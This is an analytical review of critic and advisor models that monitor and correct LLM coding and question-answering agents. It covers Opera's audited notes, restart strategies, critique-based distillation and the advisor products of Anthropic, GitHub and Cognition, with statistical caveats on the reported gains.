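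The same alarms can be nearly useless or quite helpful, depending on what the system does next. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used another 0.6-billion-parameter critic to stop coding agents that seemed likely to fail. The agent then restarted, either from scratch or with the option of using the stopped run's code changes. The new attempt did not see the earlier reasoning, which might have anchored it.

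With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, the critic's more sensitive setting stopped about 39 runs in 100. Of these, 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. The table combines the paper's rates to show what happened to the stopped runs.

| After the alarm | Failing runs rescued | Successful runs lost | Change in success | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again from nothing | 4.6 | 4.4 | +0.2 pp | 18.2% |
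| Start again with the old changes available | 6.6 | 1.4 | +5.2 pp | 43.8% |

Offering the agent the old changes turned more failing runs into successes, but most of the difference came from losing fewer successful runs. When the critic had stopped a good run by mistake, the agent could resume the work. The comparison doesn't show whether using the extra tokens for independent attempts would have worked better.

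Restarting from scratch did even worse under tighter budgets. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of coding agents with a fixed token budget shared by the first attempt and its replacement. Continuing was more successful and cheaper than restarting in 216 of 224 configurations. They also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter critic to compare runs of the same task, but after 20,000 tokens it did no better than chance.

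Even much stronger critics can make agents worse. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the effect of restarting an agent at the step that a judge model marks as the error. Expected success fell by 4 percentage points with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge and by 7 with GPT-6 Astra. Part of the loss came from restarting runs that would have succeeded.

An agent may also need a concrete sign of what went wrong, which a bare prediction of failure doesn't give. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave agents error messages and up to three retries. On a version of HotPotQA that required searching, Qwen3.5-9B recovered from 24.2% of failures that had left a visible error, such as a malformed action, but from only 1.5% of the rest.

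Specific advice can help, but not every agent benefits. Wang and colleagues tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 advised coding agents as they worked. It raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered the success rate of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to determine when to consult a stronger model for advice, and success rose by 9.9 points on average.

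### Testing a critic on 50 tasks

Because agents react so differently, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring r, d and the failure rate in a small pilot, and using the critic only if that rate is well above the threshold.

Their 50-task pilot on ALFWorld found a failure rate of 89%, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. The threshold was therefore

56/(12 + 56) = 82%.

Since 89% is above 82%, the pilot results implied an expected gain of about 4.5 percentage points (0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56). The largest gain in the full experiment was 2.8 points.

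The critic broke successes at nearly five times the rate at which it rescued failures, but there were eight times as many failures as successes. In 50 tasks, these rates amount to about five failures rescued and three successes broken. The paper describes favourable cases as those in which d/r is below 1, which is true of these counts (3/5) but not of the rates (56/12). When d/r is above 1, the paper recommends choosing among finished runs instead of intervening. Applying this recommendation to the rates would mean not using the critic on ALFWorld, the only benchmark where it helped.

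The pilot's favourable result depends on about two tasks. If the critic had rescued three tasks instead of five, r would have been about 7% and the threshold 89%, leaving no predicted gain. If the pilot ran each task three times, as the main experiments did, the critic rescued about 16 runs and broke 9. Even if the runs were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. At the pilot's rates, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.5 points would require roughly 650 tasks.

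A small pilot is much better at detecting serious harm. At MiniMax's HotPotQA rates, 50 tasks would include about 15 broken runs and two rescued ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Small pilots can also guide other choices that make a large difference. Jin and colleagues used 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark to choose between a weaker and a stronger model, and got better results at lower cost than by always using the stronger one.

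On the pilot's own tasks, the threshold test gives the same answer as comparing the success rates with and without the critic. Measuring r and d separately is more useful for predicting results at a different failure rate. Vasudev and colleagues checked the pilot only against further ALFWorld tasks and warn that rates measured on question answering probably won't apply to coding.

The high d on ALFWorld may also be partly chance, because an agent that succeeds in only one of nine runs may well fail a task on a second try that it has just solved. Running the agent twice without the critic would show how much of d the critic causes.

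## Opera: a strong critic for coding agents, and training on critiques

Vasudev and colleagues' critic could predict that a run would fail, but its standard warning didn't name the mistake. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a critic that names one mistake at a time, proposes a fix and keeps checking until the problem is gone. A second call to the critic model can block a criticism before it reaches the agent.

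In the main tests, the critic was GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, and the agents were smaller or cheaper open models.

### When the critic reviews

Opera sits between the agent and the server that runs the agent's model. It reads what the agent sends and can add at most one message. The critic can't run commands, open files or run tests, so all its evidence comes from the agent's record of the work.

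A review takes place every 5 turns, or every 10 on the longest tasks. Certain events also trigger one immediately:

- the agent has repeated a command three times, or three commands in a row have failed;
- the agent has taken six actions without a successful edit;
- the agent tries to finish.

If reviews ran only on a fixed schedule, an agent would keep repeating a broken command until the next review. Reviews triggered only by events would miss mistakes that don't trigger one, such as a confident edit to the wrong file.

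The critic can also let the agent carry on. In nearly all the settings tested, it offered a criticism in fewer than a third of its reviews.

To object, the critic has to pick one of nine types of diagnosis, such as edits to the wrong part of the code or claims of success without enough evidence. Each type has written rules on when it applies, what evidence it needs, what correction it allows and what would count as a solution. The critic must then say where the problem is, what the code does now, what should change and how to check the change. Free-form critics often give vague advice such as "consider edge cases", which leaves an agent little to act on.

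### Following a problem until it is solved

Mei and colleagues call each criticism a note, and only one note can be open at a time. A note goes through these steps:

1. The critic proposes a note, including a criterion for deciding when the problem is solved.
2. Simple filters discard notes that refer to hidden tests or repeat recent advice.
3. In the admission audit, a separate call to the critic model checks that the evidence supports the diagnosis and that the correction is necessary. It can accept or reject the note but can't rewrite it.
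4. The agent receives the note before its next turn. If the agent was trying to finish, the note replaces that attempt and the agent has to continue.
5. Later reviews can improve the advice but can't change the criterion.
6. In the release audit, the critic model closes the note only if visible evidence, such as a test result, meets the criterion.

One of the paper's examples concerns qutebrowser, a web browser. When a command could not start, the program was supposed to report this and add a hint that the command must exist. The agent attached the new message to the wrong kind of error, so a missing command would still have produced the old message. After the critic pointed this out, the agent moved the message to the right place. But the next test run still showed no hint, because the agent's code looked for the exact text "no such file or directory", while the system's message had an extra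 word before that phrase. The critic kept the note open and advised the agent to search for the phrase within the message. The next test run showed the hint, and the note closed.

In this case, the agent followed the first version of the note, but the problem remained. Opera therefore uses fixed rules to check whether the agent attempted the correction, and separately uses the critic model to judge whether the original problem is gone.

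That judgement can still be wrong, because the critic model makes it from visible evidence. A closed note doesn't guarantee that the program will pass its hidden tests. The paper's six worked examples are all successes, so they don't show how a bad note gets through the audit or what happens when it does.

### Which agents gained

Mei and colleagues used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. SWE-Bench Pro contains large problems from real software repositories, and the researchers used 100 of them. DeepSWE has 113 long engineering tasks.

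The weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 12.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, which is about 11 and 15 more tasks solved. It solved no DeepSWE tasks with or without the critic. Muse Glimmer-30B, a Meta model, nearly tripled its DeepSWE score, but its starting score was so low that the gain in points was small. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained little on the benchmarks where it already did well and substantially more on DeepSWE.

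These results fit the net-gain formula. The strong agents had few failures to fix, while Qwen3.5-9B had many on DeepSWE but a recovery rate of zero.

The researchers also adapted four earlier critics to work with Qwen3.8-27B as the agent. SWE-PRM and SWE-Search comment on the agent's steps, while LLM-as-verifier and Agentic Rubrics assess its solution when it seems finished. The table gives average success rates over three runs. The last three rows show Opera with parts removed.

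| Critic | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| SWE-PRM | 68.9% | 77.7% | 36.6% |
| SWE-Search | 70.0% | 77.3% | 38.6% |
| LLM-as-verifier | 71.2% | 78.7% | 38.9% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 71.9% | 78.3% | 39.5% |
| Opera | 73.8% | 79.3% | 41.3% |
| Opera, only diagnoses about edits | 71.9% | 79.0% | 40.1% |
| Opera, no diagnoses about edits | 70.2% | 78.3% | 39.5% |
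| Opera without audits | 68.5% | 78.3% | 36.9% |

Opera had the highest average on every benchmark, but it led the best of the earlier critics by only 0.6 to 1.9 points. Most of the critics' scores had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points across runs, so the lead could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that a strong critic of some kind helps, since all five critics raised the average on all three benchmarks.

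Agentic Rubrics achieved at least three quarters of Opera's gain on each benchmark, although it mainly checked work that looked finished. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stopping agents from submitting incomplete work.

### What the audits added

The critic depended less on particular types of diagnosis than one might expect. About 80% of its notes for Qwen3.8-27B concerned that model's edits, but when Mei and colleagues removed all the types that deal with edits, the critic still achieved 54–80% of the full gain, depending on the benchmark. They suggest that the critic can often identify the same underlying problem through a different type of diagnosis.

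Another possibility is that an agent benefits from being made to check its work again, regardless of the note's content. Kim and colleagues tested this for writing by giving the reviser critiques of other drafts. A similar test here would send generic reminders when Opera sends notes.

Removing the audits reduced the gain more, from 7.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and from 8.9 to 4.5 on DeepSWE. On SWE-Bench Pro the gain fell only from 4.0 to 3.0, which is within the variation between runs. Without its audits, Opera scored lower than all four earlier critics on Terminal-Bench and about the same as the weakest of them on DeepSWE. So any lead Opera has on these two benchmarks seems to depend on the audits.

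It is less clear how the audits help. Mei and colleagues believe the audits filter out harmful advice. But most of GPT-5.6 Sol's proposed notes reached the agent even with the audits on, so for this explanation to hold, a fairly small number of bad notes would have to do a lot of harm. The release audit may also matter, because without it the critic can close a note before the agent has solved the problem. The researchers removed both audits together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

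### More rescues and more regressions

Mei and colleagues also looked at how notes changed the results of individual tasks. The rescue rate is the share of tasks the agent solved with the critic, among those it never solved without it. The regression rate is the share of tasks the agent failed with the critic, among those it always solved without it. Both rates were higher for stronger agents.

Like the recovery and disruption rates, these two have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net effect. Some rescues and regressions also happen by chance. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail it three times in a row about half the time, and may then solve it on the next attempt without help. A better measure of the overall effect compares an agent's success in runs that received notes with its usual success on the same tasks. By that measure,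 the notes helped all four agents.

The researchers suggest that stronger agents had more of both because they act on feedback more readily, right or wrong. Qwen3.5-9B rarely started failing tasks it could already solve, but it resolved only about half of the notes about misread requirements and faulty logic. A false alarm therefore does more harm to a strong agent's results, because the agent is more likely to act on it and already solves more tasks that it could then fail.

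Success also varied with the kind of advice. Every agent succeeded more often than expected when the first note was a request to change the code. When the first note was an explanation of an error message that the agent had misread, only Qwen3.5-9B did better than expected. The other agents did slightly worse, perhaps because an agent can understand an error without knowing what to change.

### When the agent is its own critic

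Opera often worked with a weaker critic, including the agent's own model. Mei and colleagues tested each agent with its own model, a Claude model and GPT-5.6 Sol as critics. The critic improved the score in 32 of 33 combinations, excluding Qwen3.5-9B on DeepSWE.

On DeepSWE, self-critique raised the scores of Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 6.2 points each, at least as much as Claude's critiques did. For Qwen3.8-27B, this was about 70% of the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol's critiques. The critic had no knowledge that the agent lacked, so the benefit must have come from the extra computation and when and how Opera used it.

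Self-critique helped weaker agents much less. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores by at most 2.7 points, compared with at least 12.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol as critic. Mei and colleagues suspect that shared errors are the cause.

Opera's rules also made up for some of the weaknesses of self-critics. These critics kept raising new problems instead of following up on the open note. Opera blocked nearly half of their proposals before the audit, and only about a third reached the agent.

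Mei and colleagues didn't compare these gains with other uses of the same computation, such as more attempts by the agent. The method uses extra computation because the critic reads a long record of the work for every review, each proposed note that passes the filters is audited, and the agent may work for longer. They also didn't test how many tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could solve alone.

### Training on guided attempts

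Mei and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned from a critic can then do without one. They compared two ways for Qwen3.5-9B to learn from the stronger Qwen3.8-27B. In one, Qwen3.5-9B attempted the tasks while the stronger model acted as the critic. In the other, the stronger model did the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B learned from its attempts.

Both sets of training data covered the same 67 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Qwen3.5-9B had solved each task at most once in three unaided runs, but at least once with a critic's help. The researchers kept only successful attempts.

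Opera removed the critic's notes from the record because the trained model would have to work without a critic. On the 4.9% of turns where a note had arrived, Opera rewrote the note's diagnosis as the agent's own reasoning, so Qwen3.5-9B learned to produce the diagnosis itself.

They then tested the trained models without a critic on 108 tasks from other repositories and on Terminal-Bench.

| Training data for Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-Bench Pro, new repositories | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
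|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 23.6% |
| The stronger model's own attempts | 39.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B's attempts, guided by the critic | 38.9% | 25.8% |

Both kinds of training added about 10 points on the new repositories. But training on the stronger model's attempts cut the Terminal-Bench score from about 21 tasks to 7. Training on the guided attempts raised it by two tasks, which is within the variation between runs.

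Mei and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to whose actions the model learned from. The stronger model works differently, and imitating it pulls the smaller model away from habits that worked well on other tasks. In the guided attempts, every action came from Qwen3.5-9B. These attempts also include the smaller model's typical mistakes followed by corrections, which the stronger model's attempts would rarely contain.

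The agents also worked through different software on the two benchmarks. Training used OpenHands, a program that passes a model's commands to a computer, while Terminal-Bench used Terminus-2. The agents may have lost some tasks more because the format was unfamiliar than because they had become worse at programming.

The experiment leaves some doubt about how much the critiques contributed. The guided data contained more than twice as many samples (8,378 compared with 3,476), although it had only about 20% more text for the model to learn to produce. The two training runs also used different batch sizes. More importantly, the experiment did not test training on Qwen3.5-9B's own unaided successes. Those would also consist of the model's own actions, so training on them might preserve its Terminal-Bench score just as well. The critic may have helped mainly by leading to successful attempts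 at tasks that the model rarely solved alone.

The researchers tested only one student model and one benchmark outside the training domain. Jin and colleagues tried weaker critics in on-policy critique distillation, where a model also learns from its own answers.

### Learning to critique or learning from critiques

Two methods from 2025 use critiques more directly, on questions with a single answer. In Critique Fine-Tuning (CFT), a student model reads a question and an attempted answer, and learns to reproduce a stronger teacher model's critique of that answer. This practice at finding errors is meant to help the student make fewer of them. After training, the student answers questions directly, without writing critiques.

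Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation*, proposed having the student learn the corrected answer instead, with the critique as part of its input. Their method, CGD, has four steps:

1. The student answers a question x, giving y′.
2. The teacher writes a critique c of that answer.
3. The teacher writes a refined answer ŷ.
4. The student learns to produce ŷ from x, y′ and c.

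If S is the probability that the student gives to an answer, the loss is

loss = −average of log S(ŷ | x, y′, c).

CGD uses Aligner's loss with a critique added to the input. But Aligner keeps its corrector as a second model, while CGD is meant to produce a student that answers well in one pass.

The student was Llama-3.1-8B and the main teacher was Llama-3.3-70B. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained on 100,000 questions from WebInstruct, a dataset collected from the web, and compared CGD with several alternatives. Ordinary fine-tuning used the dataset's own answers. Distilled fine-tuning used the teacher's refined answers but didn't show the student its own first answer or the critique. They also tested a version of CFT that used 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests and three tests of more general reasoning.

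| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 29.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.5% | 31.6% |
| Distilled fine-tuning | 43.7% | 31.9% |
| CFT, Llama critiques | 41.5% | 32.4% |
| CFT, GPT-4o critiques | 43.5% | 36.4% |
| CGD | 46.9% | 36.7% |

The comparison with distilled fine-tuning is the most informative, because both methods train the student to write the teacher's refined answers. Adding the first answer and the critique to the input raised the averages by 3.2 and 4.8 points. The experiment doesn't show which of the two additions helped.

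Much of CGD's lead in mathematics comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. CGD scored 37.5% on it and distilled fine-tuning scored 27.5%, a difference of four problems. Without AMC23, the lead falls from 3.2 points to about 1.6.

In the paper's table, CGD leads CFT with GPT-4o by only 0.3 points on general reasoning. The text gives this lead as 4.8 points, which in the table is CGD's lead over distilled fine-tuning. CFT came within 0.3 points of CGD with half as many examples, though it had a different teacher.

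As a side effect, CFT with GPT-4o's critiques lowered the student's score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, from 76.9% to 55.6%. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues suggest that practice in writing critiques made the student worse at producing answers in a required format. They report that CGD avoided this problem. CFT seems to suit some models better than others, since it had improved Qwen2.5's mathematics scores by 4 to 10 points with little harm to its other abilities.

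Distilled fine-tuning left the IFEval score at 77.5%, so training on a teacher's answers doesn't always cause the kind of forgetting that Mei and colleagues found. Perhaps training on another model's short answers changes a student model's behavior less than training on long records of another agent's work.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also offer a proof that adding the critique gives training a better starting point. They use KL divergence to compare the student's predictions with a fixed target distribution R. They claim that the divergence can only fall when the student also sees a critique. But the step they rely on, Jensen's inequality, gives the opposite result for the average over critiques:

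KL(R ‖ average prediction) ≤ average of KL(R ‖ prediction given c).

For example, suppose the target gives two answers a 50% chance each. Half of the critiques make the student 90% confident in the first answer, and the other half make it 90% confident in the second. The student's average prediction matches the target, but its prediction after any one critique doesn't. A critique can still make training easier in practice, because the teacher wrote the refined answer after seeing that critique. But the case for CGD depends on the test results, not the proof.

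### Advisors in commercial coding agents

Companies also sell systems in which one model advises another during a task. Anthropic announced one in April 2026. According to its documentation, *Advisor tool*, the cheaper model, called the executor, decides when to ask for advice but doesn't write a question. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole record of the task so far, and the advisor returns a plan or a correction. Like the critic in Opera, the advisor has no tools of its own.

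The main difference from Opera is that the weaker model has to recognise when it needs help. Cognition, which develops the coding agent Devin, let its fast model SWE-1.5 consult Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), which summarises Cognition's own account, SWE-1.5 was poor at judging when to ask and what to ask about, and this limited the quality of the results. The later, stronger SWE-1.6 did better but still fell short of what Cognition wanted.

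Cognition got the best results from broad questions, such as what to do next, sent with the full record of the task. It also found that when the weaker model hadn't opened a file, the advisor should tell it to read the file and ask again rather than guess what the file contained.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that some models consult the advisor too rarely, and that timing matters. A reminder early in the task raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder made no measurable difference for Sonnet and slightly lowered the pass rate of Opus, the strongest of the three. On tasks where the executor would normally have waited until at least the seventh turn, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because the advisor had too little information.

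A stricter instruction requiring Haiku to consult the advisor before changing any file raised its pass rate on a coding test by about 7.5 points. A similar instruction lowered the score on a web-research test by about 4 points. Anthropic recommends consulting the advisor after the executor has done some initial exploration but before it commits to an approach, and again before it marks a hard task as finished.

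Executors also need to know how far to trust the advice. Anthropic says that the model in Claude Code, its coding agent, generally follows its advisor but points out a conflict when its own evidence contradicts a specific claim. The recommended prompt for developers includes a warning that a passing test doesn't prove the advice wrong, because the test may not cover the problem the advisor raised. The warning is sensible, but it might also make an executor more likely to accept a false alarm.

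Advice costs more than its visible text alone, because the advisor also produces hidden reasoning and must read the whole record each time, at its own higher price. It typically produces 1,400 to 1,800 tokens per consultation, including hidden reasoning, and 4,200 to 5,900 on a hard reasoning test. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut this to about a seventh with no detectable loss of accuracy, but Anthropic tried each setting on only 40 problems.

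Published results come mostly from the companies that sell these systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 5 with the stronger Claude Fable 5 as its advisor. On SWE-Bench Pro, the pair reached about 92% of the score Fable 5 achieved alone, at 63% of the cost, with roughly one consultation per task. Many studies of critics leave out this comparison with the stronger model working alone. But the article gives no score for Sonnet 5 alone, so it doesn't show how much the advice improved its score.

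GitHub built a critic called Rubber Duck into its Copilot coding agent. When a Claude model does the work, a GPT model reviews it after the agent drafts a plan, after it makes complicated changes, and after it writes tests but before it runs them. In one case, the critic found that a proposed job scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs. In another, it found that a loop kept overwriting the same entry, which silently removed three of four categories from every search.

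On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's reviews closed 74.7% of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. GitHub doesn't give the underlying scores. On harder problems, which involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with GPT-5.4's reviews.

GitHub argues that a model from another family catches errors that the first model would overlook. Its test doesn't establish this, because GitHub didn't try a second Claude model as the critic or GPT-5.4 working alone. GitHub (2026) later added the reverse arrangement, in which a Claude model reviews a GPT model's work, but gave no results for it in the announcement.

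Anthropic, by contrast, only allows advisors that are at least as capable as the executor, and says that the benefit shrinks as the executor approaches the advisor's level. Cognition got its best results when it paired Claude and GPT models that were both near the frontier. One was better at debugging, for example, and another at writing tests, so it was useful to choose which model to consult for each part of the work. Two models with similar overall scores can therefore still help each other if their strengths differ.

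Cognition also has one instance of Devin review another's code. The reviewer starts without the coding agent's history and finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, 58% of them severe. The coding agent then checks the reviewer's comments against the user's instructions and discards those that don't apply. This filter does a similar job to Opera's admission audit, but the agent applying it knows more about what the user asked for. Cognition lets other agents contribute advice, but only one agent changes the code.
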